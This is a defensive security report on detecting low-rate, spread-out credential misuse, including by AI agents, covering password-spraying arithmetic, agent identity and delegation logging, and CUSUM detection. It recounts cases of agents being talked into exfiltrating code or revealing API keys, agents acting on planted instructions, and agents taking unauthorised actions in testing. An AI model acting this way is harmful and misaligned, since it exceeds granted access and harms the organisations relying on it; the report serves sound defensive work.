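# Detecting low-rate, spread-out misuse by AI agents that hold many credentials

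## What spread-out misuse is and why limits on single accounts miss it

Spread-out misuse is the abuse of accounts or online services by dividing the activity among so many of them that each receives only a few attempts. Most defences work on one account at a time, blocking or flagging it after a set number of failed sign-ins in a set period. This report calls such a rule a per-account limit. Activity that stays under the limit on every account raises no alert, however large the total. Security teams know the problem mainly from password guessing by ordinary software. It can now also arise with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with software tools. A single agent may hold hundreds or thousands of passwords and keys and can work through them unattended.

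### Credentials, tokens and sign-in logs

A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, key, certificate or token. A token is a time-limited credential that a service issues after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to retype the password for every page. Unless the issuer binds the token to a key that only the rightful holder has, the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. Programs often use an API key instead, which is a long string they send with each request. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that fixed API keys and long-lived tokens not bound to a key do not prove who is presenting them.

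Many accounts belong to software rather than people, such as a nightly backup job or a program that moves invoices between systems. This kind of account is called an application identity, or a service principal in Microsoft's terms. An AI agent usually signs in with one of these or with credentials borrowed from the person it works for. Large organisations usually leave credential checks to an identity provider, a central system that checks a credential once and issues tokens for many services. A cloud service keeps each customer organisation in a separate area called a tenant, and the staff of one tenant cannot see another's records.

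Services log every attempt to sign in. According to *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019), each entry typically includes the time, the network address (IP address) of the device, a string that identifies its browser or program, the username and the outcome. Services deliberately leave out the password, because anyone who stole a log full of passwords could open every account in it. An analyst can therefore see that an account had one failed sign-in at 09:14, but not whether the owner mistyped the password or a stranger tried a common one. The log also doesn't show whether 10,000 other accounts had failed sign-ins that morning with the same password.

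### The arithmetic of a per-account limit

Herley and Schechter distinguish two ways of guessing passwords online. In a depth-first attack, the attacker sends many guesses at a few accounts, such as those of celebrities, and a rule that locks an account after a few failures works well against it. In a breadth-first attack, the attacker does not care which accounts open and spreads the guesses over all of them. Password spraying, the simplest form, tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Credential stuffing is a related attack that tries username and password pairs leaked from one service on another, in the hope that people have reused their passwords. It needs only one attempt per account, so a lockout rule has even fewer failures to count.

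Suppose an organisation has 10,000 accounts and blocks any account that collects 10 failures in a day. An attacker who stops at nine per account can make 90,000 guesses a day without getting any account blocked. Herley and Schechter report, from studies of leaked password files, that about 100 common passwords cover about 5 per cent of accounts. Even at one guess per account per day, the attacker can try all 100 in 100 days and open about 500 accounts, if no other defence stops them.

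Tightening the limit buys time and very little besides:

| Failures in a day that block an account | Guesses per account that stay below the limit | Guesses per day over 10,000 accounts | Days to try 100 passwords on every account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90,000 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 40,000 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |

Every row ends with the same 500 or so open accounts. The only stricter setting is a block after one failure, which would lock out anyone who mistypes a password once. Herley and Schechter cite work by Brostoff and Sasse on real sign-ins at a large university, where raising the limit from three failures to ten would have spared many honest users a lockout and let through hardly any more attacks. A careful attacker would make fewer than nine guesses anyway, because the owner's typing errors count towards the same total.

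The figure of 500 depends on that condition. Some services reject common passwords when users choose them, so a list of 100 common passwords would open few or no accounts there. Twitter and Microsoft were already rejecting a few hundred when Herley and Schechter wrote. A second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, can also stop an attacker who has guessed the password. However, of 182 websites that Lu and colleagues examined in 2018, in a survey that Herley and Schechter cite, 131 either did not lock accounts or slow guesses, or did so in a way that was easy to get round.

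The attack is clearly visible in aggregate. At one guess per account per day, the attacker produces roughly 2,000 failures for each account broken into. If one identity provider manages all 10,000 accounts, its log contains all of those failures, but a rule that checks each account separately never adds them together.

One remedy is to count failed logins by network address instead of by account. Herley and Schechter think that large providers probably do some version of this, and that it can catch guessing that stays under an account limit. But it assumes that the attacker has a fairly small pool of addresses and that honest users do not share them. Neither assumption holds when the attacker controls a network of hijacked home computers.

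### CovertNetwork-1658, a recorded slow attack

The best-documented case of the slow form used such a network. Microsoft described the network, which it calls CovertNetwork-1658, in *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* in October 2024. It consisted of hijacked home and small-office routers, most of them made by TP-Link. Microsoft judged that someone in China had built and maintained it, and that several Chinese groups used the passwords obtained through it.

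To prepare a router, the attacker exploited a flaw that let them run commands on it, downloaded a backdoor, opened a password-protected command line, and then installed a proxy, a small program that passes on other people's traffic. Password guesses sent through the router then appeared to come from an ordinary household or shop. On average, about 8,000 devices in the network were active at any given time, and about 20 per cent of them were spraying passwords.

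In about 80 per cent of cases the network made only one sign-in attempt per account per day. That is the bottom row of the table. Twenty per cent of 8,000 devices is 1,600, so a spray of one guess a day at 10,000 accounts would work out at about six guesses per device per day, a number that a few forgetful people behind one office router might produce without any help. Neither a count by account nor a count by address turns up much. (Microsoft did publish a query that groups failures by internet provider.)

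Microsoft found numerous cases in which Storm-0940, a group whose targets include think tanks, governments, law firms and defence firms, broke into an organisation using passwords the network had guessed, sometimes on the same day the network obtained them. Use of the original routers fell steeply after the security firms Sekoia and Team Cymru wrote about the network in July and August 2024. But Microsoft then saw activity rising again, and believed that the operators were acquiring new devices with altered technical fingerprints.

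CovertNetwork-1658 is evidence that slow, widely spread password guessing by conventional software works against real organisations. It is an inference that AI agents would do the same.

### Outsiders who run agents on stolen credentials

AI agents most change the work that follows the capture of credentials. Software that waits a day between guesses is old and simple, but a person used to have to find out what each captured credential opened, discard the dead ones, and decide which of the rest deserved attention. An attacker with 20,000 stolen keys and two colleagues could therefore exploit only a fraction of the keys.

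The evidence comes largely from the 8 September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of the year. In less than six hours, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that captured thousands of third-party credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* quotes Google's finding that the agents scanned for weak points, dealt with faults as they arose, and switched between IP addresses without manual intervention. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the instructions were text files that served as playbooks, and the attacker could send traffic out through the victim's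 own legitimate addresses, against which a list of known bad addresses is of little use.

Google also found an exposed server that ran a system called Recon. It held files with names such as AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md, which suggests standing instructions and notes for agents. Shortly after Google detected it, the server became a live dashboard for sorting, checking and managing stolen secrets. It listed over 23,800 of them, some of which were API keys for cloud platforms and AI models. Not every secret in such a store will still work, but if most did, the holder could make about 20,000 accesses a day while using each credential only once.

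Neither finding is itself a case of slow misuse. The campaign took six hours, and its speed alarmed Google's analysts. The closest link between AI and spraying is a line in IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German trade-press account of the same report. It describes the Russian group SANDWORM RELIC using AI for automated password spraying but gives no rate or number of accounts, so it doesn't show whether the spraying was slow.

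Google's later publications also point towards speed. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous attack chain against real targets. By the next edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on 16 November, it had. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* quotes Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee on the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to find a flaw, write an exploit and break in. She spoke of agents that reach their objectives "in seconds and minutes". Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that attackers were by then using or trying out several ready-made frameworks of cooperating agents, including ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls the results of such tools "machine-speed intrusions".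 Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) likewise found agents that used standard tools and left distinct traces.

Slow, spread-out attacks by agents using stolen credentials are for now a projection from two documented facts, that conventional software already sprays passwords slowly and that agents already handle stolen credentials in bulk. The projection seems reasonable, because an attacker who wants an agent to wait between attempts only has to say so in the instructions. The shortage of recorded cases is weak evidence against it, since fast attacks are easier to notice.

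### An organisation's own agent, and one operator with many accounts

An agent can misuse credentials that it was legitimately given. For example, an organisation may give its agent access to a few hundred databases to check their backups. The agent may then read customer records in each database, one or two at a time, because somebody has planted a misleading instruction in a file or because the agent has interpreted its task too broadly. Every sign-in succeeds because the organisation issued the credentials.

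Mandiant produced a small version of this in a test, which Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes. The testers convinced an internal assistant that looked after a company's code that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They then gave it an access token for an outside repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting site. GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, so the assistant copied sensitive internal code and sent it there. Nobody guessed a password, and the assistant never exceeded its permissions. The bill in the article's title came from a different agent, an accounting program that got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made over 15,000 costly calls in less than an hour. A simple limit on volume would catch the loop but would not stop the assistant from copying the code.

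AI developers have had similar trouble with their own systems. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents that took unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half reached an outside party, according to an executive of the security firm Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The executive's own tally is over 80, but that is one vendor's count. In October the US agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA set out ten voluntary practices for such incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The Mitiga executive objects that the monitoring part covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but leaves out identity, meaning the tokens and application identities through which a deployed agent acts.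 Mitiga has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is fair, because an agent with valid credentials for 200 services leaves its most independent record in those services' logs.

In the remaining situation, the accounts are at an AI service, and the person misusing it owns or at least controls them. A provider of AI models typically watches each customer account for heavy use and for requests that break its rules. An operator with 500 accounts can split a forbidden job into pieces and send a few from each, so that no account looks more suspicious than a curious student's. Some attackers build relays and automated registration systems to get around both the safety rules and the billing limits of commercial AI services, according to Help Net Security's report on Mandiant's findings. Other operators buy or steal access. Biometric Update reports that Google saw the average advertised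 price of an AI-related account more than double during 2026, which suggests strong demand.

### Guessing leaves failures, and a valid credential may leave none

How hard spread-out misuse is to detect depends first on whether the attacker has to guess passwords. Password spraying produces thousands of failed logins, with only a few on each account, and a defender who adds them up across accounts has evidence of an attack. Credential stuffing also produces failures, because many of the leaked username and password pairs will be out of date. An attacker who already holds a working credential signs in once and succeeds, and the log entry looks like the owner's.

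Attackers often get in with stolen or exposed credentials. In 2016 Alex Weinert of Microsoft wrote, in a passage that Herley and Schechter quote, that the company detected more than 10 million attacks on credentials a day, and that in millions of them the username and password were correct. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83 per cent of the compromises in its figures for the second half of 2025 to compromised identities. It also describes attackers who collected tokens for outside software services and used them to take data silently and in bulk. In one intrusion that SecurityBrief recounts from Google's findings, the attacker entered a cloud environment with an exposed GitHub access token, then switched on AI services there and requested more computing power.

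An attacker came across an exposed control page for an agent belonging to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The attacker asked the agent for the API key to its AI provider, received it, and used it for about three weeks. METR valued the credits at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update. A per-account limit on failed sign-ins would not stop a theft like this, because the attacker never had to guess the key.

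Attackers can also create new credentials once they are inside. Hindustan Times quotes Google on a suspected North Korean group that created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to hide its movement between systems. An administrator who skimmed the list of tokens might well have taken them for part of the company's own AI tooling.

The two kinds of access often occur in one operation. CovertNetwork-1658 guessed passwords and Storm-0940 then signed in with the ones that worked, so the failures came from one set of machines and the damage from another. When agents check thousands of harvested keys in a store like Recon's, the revoked keys produce errors, but the errors are spread across many unrelated services, each of which can examine only its own few. The attacker can then set the revoked keys aside, and the failures stop. After that, a detector that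 counts failures finds none, even if it counts them across every account in the organisation. Only successful sign-ins are left to examine, and for each one somebody has to establish whether this source normally uses these accounts and, if the source is an agent, whether its task called for them.

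## Recording which agent used which credential

An analyst can check whether a source normally uses an account only if the log identifies the source, and logs often don't identify agents. Suppose Joy Okafor, a database administrator, lets an agent work under her sign-in. When the agent opens a payroll table, the payroll service records that j.okafor opened it. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who work for a company that sells controls for agents, point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that nobody can tell the agent's action from hers in any later log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, describes the same fault as a gap in accountability.

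Shared accounts hide which agent acted. If 30 agents use the account svc-ops, every log entry shows only that name, and one agent's two improper reads a day are mixed in with thousands of proper ones by the other 29. *Assembly Required*, an article from the identity specialists' association IDPro, calls an agent whose credentials carry no such context "a privileged insider with no audit trail".

Organisations commonly seem to run agents on shared API keys or on credentials inherited from people. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite survey figures in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The figures show 45.6 per cent running agents on shared API keys, and others letting agents inherit people's credentials. Survey answers are a rough guide, but a count of actual software is consistent with them. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*,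 cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools. Of these, 53 per cent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program obtain limited access without holding anyone's password.

### A separate identity for each running agent

The first step is to give every agent an identifier. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. Because anyone could put another agent's identifier in a request, the agent also needs a credential that ties its identifier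 to a cryptographic key.

Registering agents by hand is impractical when each one exists for only a few minutes. The platform that starts an agent can issue its credential automatically, after checking things the agent cannot choose for itself, such as the machine it runs on and the service account that launched it. SPIFFE, an open framework that many companies already use for ordinary software, works this way. Oswal and Cadeddu's system does something similar with credentials that expire within minutes, so the platform can cut an agent off by not issuing the next one.

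Identifying each running copy of an agent separately can be too fine-grained for detecting slow misuse. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. If 300 copies each read one customer record and then shut down, a count by copy shows 300 agents with one read each, so it has the same weakness as the per-account limit. The log therefore needs to identify both the instance (the running copy) and the deployment (the configuration of model, instructions and tools that all 300 copies share).

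An identifier must also still refer to the same agent after that agent is retired. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an author at Anthropic, would give each agent on a large hosting platform an identifier that the platform never reuses. Otherwise, an analyst reviewing activity from three months earlier may blame an agent that did not exist at the time. South recommends purging a retired agent's identity and permissions from every connected system. Purging the permissions is sensible, but somebody should keep a record of what the old identifier referred to.

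### A token that names both the agent and the person

Most agents act for somebody, so an identity for the agent covers only half of what the log needs. A delegation record is the part of a token or log entry that names both the agent that acted and the person or system it acted for. OAuth has a standard procedure for producing one, called token exchange:

1. Okafor signs in and approves the agent's access, which produces a token that stands for her.
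2. The agent sends that token to the identity provider, together with proof of its own identity.
3. The identity provider checks both, applies the organisation's rules, and issues a new token for one service.
4. The service reads the two names from the new token and copies them into its log.

The new token contains a list of labelled statements, called claims. A shortened example, with remarks after the slashes, looks like this:

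```
{
  "iss": "company-idp",         // identity provider that issued the token
  "sub": "j.okafor",            // person whose authority the agent is using
  "act": {
    "sub": "backup-check/7f3a"  // agent that is acting: deployment/instance
  },
  "aud": "orders-db",           // service that should accept the token
  "scope": "read",              // what the token permits
  "exp": 1793611200,            // expires 2 November 2026, 09:20 UTC
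  "jti": "tok-58213",           // identifier of this token, safe to log
  "cnf": { "jkt": "9Qx..." }    // fingerprint of the key the agent must hold
}
```

The "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the agent using the token. Without it, the orders database would receive a token for j.okafor and log only her name.

The IETF draft puts the person in "sub" but the agent in a different claim, "client_id", which identifies the program that requested the token. A company that buys software from several suppliers may well receive both formats, and whoever builds the log has to map them to the same field. South also warns that some MCP servers let any program register itself and receive a client identifier with no link to a real developer or organisation. Such an identifier can be used to group requests, but not to find out who is responsible for them.

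If an agent hands part of its work to another agent, a further exchange can build a chain by placing the earlier actor inside the "act" claim of the later one. This can work inside one company but is unreliable across companies because, according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard exists for checking a chain of several steps. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, adds that current tokens were designed for a single administrative domain and a small number of steps. A service at the end of the chain may be able to identify only its immediate caller, which is a problem if five agents at different firms are all working for the same person.

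### Short-lived tokens that work only with a key

A delegation record is misleading if a thief can use the token that carries it, because the log would then name Okafor and her agent for something neither of them did. Binding the token to a key largely solves this, and OAuth's standard for doing so is called DPoP. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the identity provider puts a fingerprint of the public one in the token (the "cnf" claim above). With each request, the agent signs a short message using the private key. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint and refuses the request if they don't match. A thief who copies the token from a log or a crash report can't use it without the private key.

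A key-bound entry is good evidence that a particular key took part in the request, but weaker evidence of what controlled the key. Ganesan considers malicious code that runs on the same machine as the agent, with the same permissions. If secure hardware holds the private key, the code can't copy it but can still use the hardware to sign something. The log also looks normal when the right agent, with the right key, follows an instruction that somebody planted in a file.

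Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token is useful, but they make it harder to add up an agent's activity. An agent that renews its token every ten minutes uses 144 in a day and more than 4,000 in a month. A detector that groups activity by token would find thousands of sources that each did very little. The token identifier is useful for tracing a single use back to when the token was issued, but the detector has to total activity by agent, deployment, person or task.

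### One task identifier and a credential broker

A task identifier is a value that the platform creates when someone gives an agent a job and that every service copies into its log until the job ends. The IETF draft describes something similar, called a transaction token. When a request passes through several internal services, the first can exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token, whose unique number every service in the chain can record. But each number covers only one transaction. An agent that checks 300 databases over two weeks starts at least 300 transactions, so an analyst needs another value to group them.

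The agent should not supply its own task identifier. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an easy mistake with the same weakness, in which an agent's software writes the caller's name in the request and the service accepts it, so the agent in effect chooses who it is. The identity provider or the platform should put the task identifier in the signed token, where the agent can't alter it without breaking the signature.

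A credential broker supplies much of the remaining information. This separate program holds the credentials and either gives the agent a short-lived token or makes the call on its behalf. One reason to use a broker is that the IETF draft forbids giving the language model itself access to any credential, so that planted text cannot cause the model to reveal it. For detection, the broker is useful because it sits between the agent and many different services and can write a single log covering all of them.

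The two designs produce different logs. A broker that hands out tokens records only that it issued one, though the agent may make 50 reads with it before it expires. Those reads appear only in the database's log, so the analyst has to join the two logs by token identifier. A broker that makes the calls itself can record all 50 reads. Either kind of broker should also log the requests it refuses, since a series of refusals across unrelated services may be the only failures that an agent with valid credentials ever produces.

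Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is a detailed design for such a broker. Each time it signed or refused a request, it would record the agent, the person who authorised it, the action, the target and the outcome. It would sign these records with a key the agent can't access. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. Oswal and Cadeddu have a working system in private pilots, in which an agent asks permission before each action and the system records every decision. They acknowledge that the check delays every request and that agents stop work if the checking system goes down.

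South describes a gateway for older services that accept only an API key. The gateway inspects the agent's detailed token and exchanges it for a plain key. The service then logs the gateway's key for every agent, so the gateway has to keep its own record of which agent made which call.

An outsider with a stolen key will not go through the victim's broker, so there will be no delegation record. If the broker is the only legitimate route to a service, an access in the service's log with no matching entry in the broker's log needs an explanation. This check works only if staff don't keep copies of the key in their own scripts, but in many companies they do.

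### The fields to keep

The table below lists what to record for each use of a credential. The right-hand column compares each field with the minimum audit fields in the IETF draft.

| Field | What to store | In the IETF draft's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time of the event in UTC, and the time the log received it | Yes, one timestamp |
| Agent | Instance and deployment | Yes, one agent identifier |
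| Principal | Person or system the agent acted for | Yes, when there is one |
| Credential identifier | Token identifier, hash, or a number the broker assigned; never the secret | No |
| Source | Network address, machine and key fingerprint | No |
| Target | Service, and the account or resource within it | Yes |
| Action | Operation the agent requested | Yes |
| Arguments | Values that decide the effect, such as recipient, amount or record number | No |
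| Result | Success or failure, and how much data came back | Partly: whether the service allowed the request |
| Task identifier | One value for the whole job | Partly: an identifier for the transaction or request |

Two of the seven items in the draft's list are not in the table: any risk assessment that influenced the decision, such as a warning that the agent's machine was out of date, and any later revocation, with its cause. Both are worth keeping. For example, an analyst who finds that an agent suddenly stopped using a credential will want to know whether somebody had revoked it.

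The most serious omission for detecting slow misuse is the arguments of each action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observes that the draft requires a record of the action but not of the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An entry that says "read, orders-db, allowed" could describe either a check on last night's backup or a look at a customer's home address. If the agent looks at one address a day, the number of reads and the list of databases won't change much, so the arguments are almost the only evidence available.

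Arguments are also the most sensitive part of the log. When an agent attempts an undefined action, Oswal and Cadeddu's system records only the parameter names, because nobody has decided which values are safe to store. This caution is reasonable, since a log full of customer numbers and email addresses is worth stealing. A workable compromise is to store a keyed hash of each sensitive value, a scrambled form that only someone with the secret key can compute. An analyst can then count how many different customers an agent looked up without learning who they were. An ordinary hash would not protect a six-digit customer number, because a thief could hash all one million possibilities and look for a match.

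The draft advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token. Logging a hash is safe for a long random API key but not for a password, because an attacker might guess the password and check the guess against the hash. For passwords, the broker should assign a number to each version and log that number.

### Five events, before and after

Suppose Okafor's company has 30 agents on the shared account svc-ops, and that she has also lent her own sign-in to one of them. Over ten days, five services write the following entries among many thousands of others:

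| Event | Time | Service | Account | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Nov, 09:12 | Orders database | svc-ops | Read | Success |
| 2 | 4 Nov, 14:40 | Payroll database | svc-ops | Read | Success |
| 3 | 5 Nov, 10:05 | Support archive | j.okafor | Read | Success |
| 4 | 9 Nov, 11:31 | Contracts store | svc-ops | Read | Success |
| 5 | 12 Nov, 16:58 | File-sharing service | j.okafor | Share | Success |

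Nothing connects these entries. Any of the 30 agents could have made events 1, 2 and 4, and Okafor could have made events 3 and 5 herself. Combining all five logs doesn't help, because the accounts are busy and every attempt succeeded. An investigator could ask Okafor about event 5, but if she says it wasn't her, there is no way to check.

With the added fields, the same events look like this:

| Event | Agent | Principal | Credential | Task | Arguments |
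|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | backup-check/7f3a | j.okafor | tok-58213 | T-481 | Customer table, 2 rows |
| 2 | backup-check/7f3a | j.okafor | tok-58977 | T-481 | Salary table, 1 row |
| 3 | None | j.okafor | tok-59102 | None | Ticket 5520 |
| 4 | backup-check/91c0 | j.okafor | tok-60418 | T-481 | Signed contract, 1 file |
| 5 | backup-check/91c0 | j.okafor | tok-61733 | T-481 | 1 file to an outside address |

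Okafor read the support ticket herself. The other four events belong to task T-481, a nightly check that the backups have finished. That check doesn't require access to salaries or signed contracts, let alone sending a file outside the company.

The investigator can link these events mainly through the task identifier. Each event used a different token, and the platform restarted the agent partway through, so events 4 and 5 came from a different instance. Grouping by deployment would bring in every other backup check the company ran, and grouping by Okafor would bring in event 3. The events may still have an innocent explanation, such as a later instruction from Okafor to the agent, but the investigator now knows which agent's instructions to read.

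### Which parts exist and which are proposals

OAuth, token exchange and DPoP are finished standards. SPIFFE is widely used, and Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of Vault, a popular credential store, accepts SPIFFE identities directly. South lists identity products for agents from Microsoft and Okta, among others, but found that they worked together only to a limited extent. Ganesan reports that large identity providers have adopted a newer form of token exchange that lets them decide which applications an agent may reach.

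The framework that would tie these parts together is still a draft. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which means that the group will work on it and the text can still change. Minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026) record strong support, but also that participant Yaron Sheffer complained that the proposal felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left the relation between WIMSE's own methods and OAuth unclear. Several of the documents the proposal relies on were also drafts. In mid-2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed the group's architecture, identifier and credential formats as unfinished.

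Zhao points out that the draft creates no legal duty, even where it says that deployments "MUST" record something. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on the next steps.

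A company can keep proper records of its own agents without waiting for any of this. It can give each deployment its own application identity, stop letting agents use people's sign-ins, route calls through a gateway, and log the ten fields there. Tracking an agent through another company's systems is much harder, and there is no standard tool for it yet.

### Gaps that hide slow misuse

A company can record the right fields and still miss the evidence, often because sign-ins are split across logs. Microsoft's Entra ID, a widely used identity provider, keeps one log for sign-ins by people at a keyboard, another for sign-ins that software makes on a person's behalf, and a third for sign-ins by application identities. Agents mostly appear in the last two, but a security team that built its alerts years ago to catch stolen staff passwords may be watching only the first. If an agent alternates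 between a person's token and its own application identity, a rule that runs on only one log will undercount its activity.

Many services also record changes but not successful reads. Amazon's CloudTrail, the main audit log for Amazon's cloud, omits reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns on logging for them. The usual reason is cost, since reads greatly outnumber changes. But misuse through a valid credential may consist entirely of successful reads. In the example above, the log would omit events 1, 2 and 4 and show only that one file was shared. A company that can't afford to log every read can start with the stores that hold personal data and secrets.

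Clock differences cause subtler errors. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, a server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent sends the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. If the approval server's clock ran five seconds fast, it would log the approval at 10:02:16, and the approved email would look unauthorised. An error of a few seconds doesn't affect a count of accesses per day, but it matters a good deal when an analyst has no shared identifier and has to match entries from two services by time, particularly if dozens of agents are active in the same minute. Time zone differences can do more damage, because a one-hour difference moves some late-evening events into the next day's total.

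Entries can also go missing. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's entry for one email has no correlation identifier (a shared number that links entries across logs) and names no approval, and a storage migration has destroyed the approval server's log for that hour. Nobody can then establish whether a person approved the email. The same hour's loss would barely affect the detection of a fast attack with thousands of attempts. For a campaign that touches each service once, that hour may have held the service's only entry. (Checking whether a log is complete and unaltered is a job for the audit of an agent's credentials.)

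The last gap is how long logs are kept. A log that keeps entries for 30 days can hold at most 30 days of a 100-day password spray. If an agent reads one record from a different database each day for 300 days, an analyst with 90 days of logs sees at most 90 of the 300 visits, and none if the investigation begins four months after the last one.

Storing these entries often costs less than people expect. At about one kilobyte per entry, a million uses a day take up roughly 365 gigabytes a year before compression. If that is still too much, the company can keep full entries for a few months and a daily summary for longer, with one row for each combination of agent, task, principal and target account. The summary must list accounts separately, because a row that records only 40 reads by an agent on Tuesday can't show whether it read the same account each time or 40 different ones.

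The records that link tokens to agents, people and tasks also have to be kept as long as the longest-kept log that refers to them. Suppose the database keeps its log for a year, but the broker deletes its issue records after 30 days and the agent platform deletes its record of each instance when the instance shuts down. After a month, the database log still shows that tok-58213 read two rows of the customer table, but if the database logged only the token identifier, nobody can tell whose token it was.

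## Adding up weak evidence across many accounts

Once all sign-ins go into one set of records, an analyst can count failures across the whole organisation instead of account by account. A spread-out campaign is easier to spot in that total if the total varies little when nobody is attacking.

If the organisation with 10,000 accounts averages 0.05 failed sign-ins per account per day, or one every 20 days, it has 500 failures a day on average. If the failures are independent, the daily total follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is therefore the square root of 500, or about 22.

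An attacker who makes one failed attempt on each of 200 accounts raises that day's total to about 700 failures. That is about 9 standard deviations above the average and would almost never happen by chance. No single account looks odd, though, because on an ordinary day about 490 accounts have at least one failure and about 12 have two or more.

An attacker who tries only 20 accounts a day is much harder to detect. The daily total rises from 500 failures to 520, an increase of less than one standard deviation, and nearly one ordinary day in five has more than 520. Guessing common passwords at this pace would open only one account every 100 days, at the earlier rate of about 2,000 failures for each account opened. But someone with a good list of leaked passwords needs far fewer guesses, so attacks this small still matter.

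### Accumulating the excess over time

Twenty extra failures disappear in one day's variation, but they recur every day, whereas chance pushes the total down about as often as up. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, exploits this difference. The analyst updates one number each day:

```
S(t) = max(0, S(t-1) + x(t) - mean - k)
```

Here x(t) is the number of failures on day t and the mean is the ordinary average of 500. The allowance k makes S drift back towards zero when nothing is wrong. Taking the maximum with zero stops S from going negative. Without it, an ordinary month could push S down to about minus 300, and an attack would have to make up that deficit before anyone noticed. The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

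The usual rule of thumb, which Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, also follow, is to set k to half the increase one wants to detect. For 20 extra failures a day, k is 10. With h set to 112, an invented fortnight might look like this, with the campaign starting on day 4:

| Day | Failures | Failures minus 510 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | −23 | 0 |
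| 2 | 516 | +6 | 6 |
| 3 | 495 | −15 | 0 |
| 4 | 528 | +18 | 18 |
| 5 | 509 | −1 | 17 |
| 6 | 541 | +31 | 48 |
| 7 | 498 | −12 | 36 |
| 8 | 533 | +23 | 59 |
| 9 | 526 | +16 | 75 |
| 10 | 507 | −3 | 72 |
| 11 | 539 | +29 | 101 |
| 12 | 515 | +5 | 106 |
| 13 | 530 | +20 | 126 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the tenth day of the campaign, although the worst day, with 541 failures, was less than two standard deviations above the average. With these settings the rule catches a campaign of 20 attempts a day in about 11 days on average. It raises a false alarm about every 600 days, provided that the days are independent and the counts really are Poisson. Other thresholds give a different balance:

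| Threshold h | Average days to catch 20 attempts a day | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 100 |
| 90 | 9 | 240 |
| 112 | 11 | 600 |
| 140 | 14 | 1,800 |

The delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h. Doubling h from 70 to 140 adds a week to the delay and makes false alarms about 18 times rarer, a tradeoff most security teams would probably accept.

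If the attacker slows down further, to five attempts a day, the excess is smaller than the allowance, and the rule with k = 10 and h = 112 takes about 120 days to raise an alarm. Lowering k to 2.5 and raising h to about 270 shortens the delay to about 80 days while keeping the false-alarm rate the same. Slowing down therefore lets the attacker make about 400 attempts before the alarm, compared with about 220 at the faster rate, but making them takes two and a half months.

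### Looking at one slice of the total

A weak campaign is also easier to detect against a smaller background. Suppose the attacker's 20 attempts all carry the same unusual browser string, which normally accounts for 5 of the 500 daily failures. The standard deviation of the daily count for that string is the square root of 5, about 2.2, so 20 more failures are about 9 standard deviations above the average, as conspicuous as 200 attempts were in the full total.

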